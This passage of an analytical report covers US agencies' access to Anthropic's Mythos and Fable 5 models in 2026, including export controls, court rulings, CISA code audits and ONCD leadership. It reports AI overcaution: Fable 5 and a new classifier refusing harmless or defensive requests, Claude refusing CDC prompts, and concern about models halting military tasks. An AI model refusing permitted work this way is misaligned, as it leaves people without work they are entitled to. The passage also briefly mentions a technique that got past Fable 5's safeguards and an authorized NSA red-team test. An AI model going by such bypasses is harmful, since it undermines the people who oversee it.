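The second account concerns only the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. A US official told the defense editor of The Economist that these teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. This is compatible with the first account, since Anthropic distributed Mythos 5 through Glasswing. But it doesn't fully explain the loss, because Glasswing did not close and Anthropic had left Mythos Preview available, so the red teams should have been able to return to the older model. The official may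 have meant only Mythos 5, or the teams' authority may have had some other limit that nobody has described.

The third possible explanation is the supply-chain dispute, which DiMolfetta (2026) put in the headline of the Nextgov/FCW version, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The Pentagon's designation cannot explain the timing by itself, because the NSA had used Anthropic's models for months while it was in force. The designation may have mattered indirectly, because the agency's classified contract with Anthropic was still unfinished in late May. Without an ordinary contract, the red teams would have depended on a program that Anthropic ran for its partners.

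Most likely, the order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and the red teams had no other way to use it. Other parts of the NSA probably had better access. The second person who spoke to Defense One said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, and the contract may have been one of those arrangements.

### What the order left alone

Anthropic announced on June 12 that the order did not affect any of its other models, which included Mythos Preview. Defense One reported that CISA still had full access to that model on June 17, so the order at most kept the agency from upgrading.

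No outlet reported that a civilian agency had lost access to Mythos 5, or had ever had it. Some civilian employees may have tried Fable 5 during the three days it was available. Most CIOs had no version of Mythos, so the order affected their chances of getting access more than their current work.

The ban also caused less damage to private defenders than some of them claimed. On June 14, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, to lift it. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). But Glasswing members still had Mythos Preview, which they had been using since April. The executives also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is a fair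 argument against the ban but also means that defenders had alternatives.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, made a better argument. She told Bloomberg Government that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the restriction left them even less. On June 22 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months.

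### Senator Warner's remark

Many people came to associate the ban with a claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA. The claim came from Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed this account to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

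The Economist quoted the remark on June 14, and it spread widely on social media about a week later, according to Tom's Hardware. The magazine's defense editor then posted a correction. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was an authorized red-team test on internal networks. Mythos had not escaped or attacked anyone. Tom's Hardware added that the testers had used Mythos with other tools.

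The correction establishes that the testers had permission, but not how far they got, since a red team can also break into a system. The best evidence of how far they got is still the Associated Press's anonymous official, who claimed only that Mythos had found flaws within hours, a much smaller claim than Warner's. The NSA declined to comment, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, so the public has Senator Warner's memory of a briefing to weigh against two accounts from unnamed officials, who may be the same person.

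The test probably had little to do with the export controls. Rudd must have briefed Warner by June 11, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only on June 9, so the red team was almost certainly using Mythos Preview, which Lutnick did not restrict.

Even the modest version of the story helped the CIOs' case. Classified systems are usually better protected than a civilian department's network, so if Mythos could find flaws in them within hours, it would probably find many in the Treasury's systems.

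### The permission of June 26

Lutnick partly reversed himself after two weeks of daily talks. On June 26 he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have access to Mythos 5. Semafor, which broke the story, reported that the permission covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, also mentioned agencies.

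Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission applied only to organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and could tighten the license rules again if circumstances changed. He said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, but did not elaborate.

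Fable 5 remained restricted, even though it was the model with more safeguards. One explanation is that officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

None of the coverage names an agency on the list. Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AFP story that ran in Deccan Chronicle, called them a small group of cybersecurity firms. Neither description sounds much like a federal department. The NSA and CISA would have been natural choices, and the Treasury had been asking since April, but there is no public evidence that any of the three was included.

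On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. A CIO who had lost patience with Anthropic could not have avoided the problem by switching to OpenAI's newest model.

### The end of the controls

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also caused Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

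On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on July 1.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. By June 30, Anthropic had restored it for a set of US organizations approved on June 26 and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Nobody needed an export license any more, but Anthropic was apparently still unwilling to extend access without the government's agreement.

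Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models, along with technical staff and computing power for testing and research. It would also take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. These promises mostly helped officials who evaluate AI models and would have done little for a CIO who wanted to scan a payroll system.

### What the CIOs got from these measures

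The CIOs had wanted to know whether they could deal with Anthropic and how to get Mythos, implement it and use it for scans. Lutnick's letters affected each of these requests, though they concerned export licenses and could not be expected to answer the questions fully.

The June 26 permission was the closest agencies came to an answer on whether they could deal with Anthropic. If the reports are right, Lutnick, a member of the Cabinet, had approved some government agencies to use the company's most powerful model, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket prohibition. But he could speak only for Commerce, so his approval did not commit ONCD or OMB to anything or remove the Pentagon's designation.

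The export controls probably made it less clear, for a while, how agencies could get access. CIOs had already been unsure where to apply, and Commerce now controlled a list with no published procedure for getting on it. Lifting the controls removed the need for the list, but an agency that asked Anthropic for Mythos 5 in early July might still have had to wait for the government to agree.

The controls also made implementation harder, because for two weeks a CIO would have had to consider the nationality of everyone who might use the model. Most federal employees are citizens, but agencies rely heavily on contractors, and the Energy Department's laboratories employ many foreign scientists. The June 26 exemption covered the "foreign national employees" of approved organizations, but the published passages do not mention contractors.

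That difficulty ended on June 30, but a more lasting one remained. An agency that built its scanning program around one model could lose access to that model overnight, for reasons unrelated to the agency's own actions. A sensible CIO would now want a second model ready, preferably from another company, and a way to continue the work without either.

The measures did not help CIOs with scanning. Fable 5 was the only one of the models that agencies could get without vetting, and Anthropic had designed its safeguards to block that kind of work.

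The CIOs had also complained about silence from ONCD. On June 30, at the end of the dispute, Anthropic wrote that it had spent the past ten weeks working closely with ONCD, the Treasury, Commerce and other offices on the approach behind the June 2 executive order. ONCD had therefore been talking to Anthropic since about the third week of April, during much of the period when, according to one of Nextgov/FCW's sources, it told agencies nothing about Mythos.

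## Agency use and White House direction from July to December 2026

After the export controls ended on June 30, civilian agencies could again buy any of Anthropic's public models. Mythos was harder to get because Anthropic still vetted every organization that used it and was still consulting the government about access to Mythos 5. An agency CIO therefore needed the company's approval and probably the administration's as well. By early July, CISA was using Mythos on the government's software.

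### CISA's search of government code

Reuters reported on July 6, citing three people familiar with the matter, that CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government software (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). CISA was running the model on code repositories, where programmers store source code, to find flaws that foreign spies or criminals could use.

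CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team conducted the audits. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*, the team conducts security assessments and simulated attacks across the federal government. Two of the sources said the audits had already turned up a large number of vulnerabilities. They did not disclose how many, how serious the flaws were, or which agencies' code the team had searched.

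A "large number" of findings is hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone had checked them. Outside firms had rejected some of Mythos Preview's findings in open-source software and downgraded many others. There is no public figure for how many of the flaws CISA found have been fixed.

The audits went further than the plan officials had discussed in June for CISA to scan other agencies' networks. The audits searched source code, which was close to what the Treasury's CIO had wanted since April, although nobody has reported that the Treasury's code was included.

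CISA had moved quickly. As late as June 17, ONCD had not set clear parameters for CISA's use of Mythos. Either ONCD set them in the next three weeks or CISA went ahead without them, and a CIO who had been told to wait would have wanted to know which.

In CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*, Bronwen Aker, an analyst at the security firm Black Hills Information Security, criticized the lack of detail about whether Mythos was scanning code the government had written or software built by contractors and vendors. She said "the public has a right to know which one this is." The difference matters because a flaw in a vendor's product can affect many agencies at once.

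The sources' description does not settle her question, because a repository the government maintains may contain code that a contractor wrote. CISA had good reason not to name the agencies, since attackers would be interested in any department with many unpatched flaws. But it could have said whether the count included contractors' code, which would not have helped an attacker much.

CISA gave no official reply. In June, one of its representatives told Reuters he would check whether there was anything to share, then stopped responding. Anthropic did not comment. The account therefore depends on three anonymous sources, though it is consistent with earlier reports that CISA had received the model.

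No ban on CISA's use of Anthropic's products was in force, so CPO Magazine's headline that CISA was using Mythos "Despite Government Ban" is misleading.

### Other agencies and other models

At least two other civilian agencies bought Claude rather than Mythos. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) signed orders for Claude with the reseller Carahsoft in May and July, according to contract records cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Energy Department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, which the department first bought in 2024.

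Nextgov/FCW reported in June that a "general prohibition" kept people from engaging further with Anthropic, but the FCC placed one order a few weeks before the story and another a few weeks after it. If the prohibition existed, it either did not apply to the FCC or did not cover ordinary purchases of Claude. The first is quite possible, because the FCC is an independent commission and the White House may not have sent it the same instructions as the Cabinet departments.

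NASA may have had Mythos. In its August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned news reports from around mid-April that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying the model. If the reports were correct, NASA was one of the first civilian agencies to use it, less than two months after cutting off at least some access to Anthropic's services to comply with the president's ban. But the court was only repeating press reports, and they conflict with Greg Barbaccia's doubtful statement in late April that no federal agency had deployed Mythos.

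Anthropic told the same court that it had extended access to "government partners" and was in frequent contact with several agencies and departments about how best to use Mythos. It did not name them in the passages the court quoted.

Agencies also had more alternatives by July. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which CPO Magazine described as possibly similar to Mythos in its capabilities. OpenAI said the model would help only with legitimate defensive security work. That could have made it more useful to a CIO than Fable 5, which refused even defenders' requests to search for vulnerabilities, but it depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards could identify defenders. It is unclear whether any agency used a rival model to scan its own code or got one on special terms.

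### Instructions for using the models

It is also unclear whether OMB, ONCD, CISA or GSA issued any instructions after June on using Mythos or similar models. OMB's public list of memoranda had nothing on the subject as of July 9. The June executive order required CISA to issue guidance by July 2, but CISA could have met much of that requirement without mentioning Mythos. The voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered was still in development in July.

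Agencies could also have received instructions privately. CISA must have had permission to search other agencies' code, though that may have come only from the agencies themselves.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the administration had no clear public position by early September. Simona Grossi, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that it was hard to say what the administration's stance on the company was. A published policy on how agencies should use Anthropic's most powerful model would have made that stance much clearer. However, Grossi was talking about the company's treatment in general and may not have been following guidance to CIOs.

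### The August ruling

The courts gave civilian agencies a clearer answer on whether they could deal with Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin granted the company summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She struck down the supply-chain-risk designation under section 3252 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She also barred the administration from enforcing the government-wide ban.

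The government's case had weakened since March. By August, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers had backed away from their main argument, which concerned a back door into Claude, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They still argued that the Pentagon could not trust the company, partly because of its criticism in the press. Judge Lin ruled that the government could not impose such broad penalties on a company mainly for criticizing it.

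Lin also counted the government's interest in Mythos against it, so the agencies' demand for the model helped Anthropic in this case. The administration was discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work, and its lawyers offered no evidence to explain why it would do so if it considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation, under section 4713.

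### What Lutnick and Michael said in September

Less than a week after the ruling, two senior officials described the government's relations with Anthropic in very different ways. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had put Anthropic's two newest models under export control less than three months earlier, appeared with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on September 2. Lutnick then told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together".

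The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the department and in the defense industrial base. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its components to remove Anthropic's products had expired on September 1.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, told FedScoop that the two statements were contradictory. As policy they were, since it makes little sense for one department to celebrate its partnership with a company that another treats as a danger to national security. But the two men could both have been correct about the law, because Lin had struck down only one of the two designations. Lawyers who spoke to FedScoop thought Michael was probably referring to the one still in force.

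His mention of the industrial base is harder to explain. A contractor that read his post might reasonably have thought Hegseth's broader order to contractors, which Lin had just struck down, was still in effect. Grossi said the government would have to explain how it could carry out the remaining designation without violating Lin's injunction.

Michael's post did not change what civilian CIOs could buy, but it may have made some of them nervous. Grossi warned that others might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. She was thinking of the market, but CIOs whose departments answer to the president could have had a similar worry.

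### The appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation

On September 25 the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim, which Lin had accepted a month earlier, that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

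Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is a better argument than the one about a back door, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic interfering. Something similar had already happened at a civilian agency in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

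The example also shows the limits of Katsas's concern. The monitoring system in Claude Gov, the military's version, could record risky prompts but not block them. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically. Claude Gov might still have refused a task because of its training, but the Pentagon tested each model before deploying it, and a deployed model does not change on its own.

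Katsas and Lin also disagreed about how far a court should second-guess the Pentagon. The appeals court majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the decision. Lin accepted that courts owed the government deference on national security but thought the government's words and actions undermined the reasons it gave.

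Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they carry some weight because full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

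As of late November, then, Anthropic was still barred from Pentagon contracts, while civilian agencies had a final judgment against the government-wide ban.

### New leadership at ONCD

Axios reported on November 19 that Sean Cairncross, the director of the office that CIOs had complained about in June, was leaving. In the first version of the story, two sources said he did not want to serve another two years and had timed his departure so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They described the departure as amicable.

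Other accounts were less favorable to Cairncross. The White House aide Stephen Miller reportedly pushed to replace him, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). A source said Trump "fully supported" firing him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*). Officials had also questioned his expertise in the spring, which makes these accounts believable. The White House confirmed only that he was leaving.

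None of these accounts connects his departure with the complaints about Mythos. His departure came amid a series of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights, a global Outlook outage and disruptions to the NSA's classified network. Officials said they had no indication that a coordinated cyberattack had caused the failures.

Axios reported that Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after the export controls took the company's models offline. ONCD was therefore closely involved with Anthropic, as it had been in the spring, but Axios did not report whether the meetings covered access for civilian agencies. Thomas Lind, ONCD's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

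Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, to replace Cairncross. The first reports said she would run the office as acting director. On November 23, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton would run it temporarily while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Federal law often bars a nominee from serving in the same post in an acting capacity, which may be why the plan changed. Clayton would also keep his existing duties on intelligence and AI, so ONCD's interim leader would be part-time.

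Davies was probably directly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon's CIO was one of two officials who recommended the section 3252 designation to Hegseth in March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the CIO then ordered components to remove the company's products. The court didn't name the CIO, but Matishak wrote in November that the Senate had confirmed Davies to the post about a year earlier, so she would have held it at the time. A CIO at a civilian agency hoping for Mythos might find that discouraging, although Davies was acting for the Pentagon then and would have a different job at ONCD.

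CISA also lacked a permanent director. Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive, but LoSapio put his confirmation at risk on November 19 by refusing to tell senators who won the 2020 election. A Republican and a Democratic senator each said they would place a hold on the nomination.
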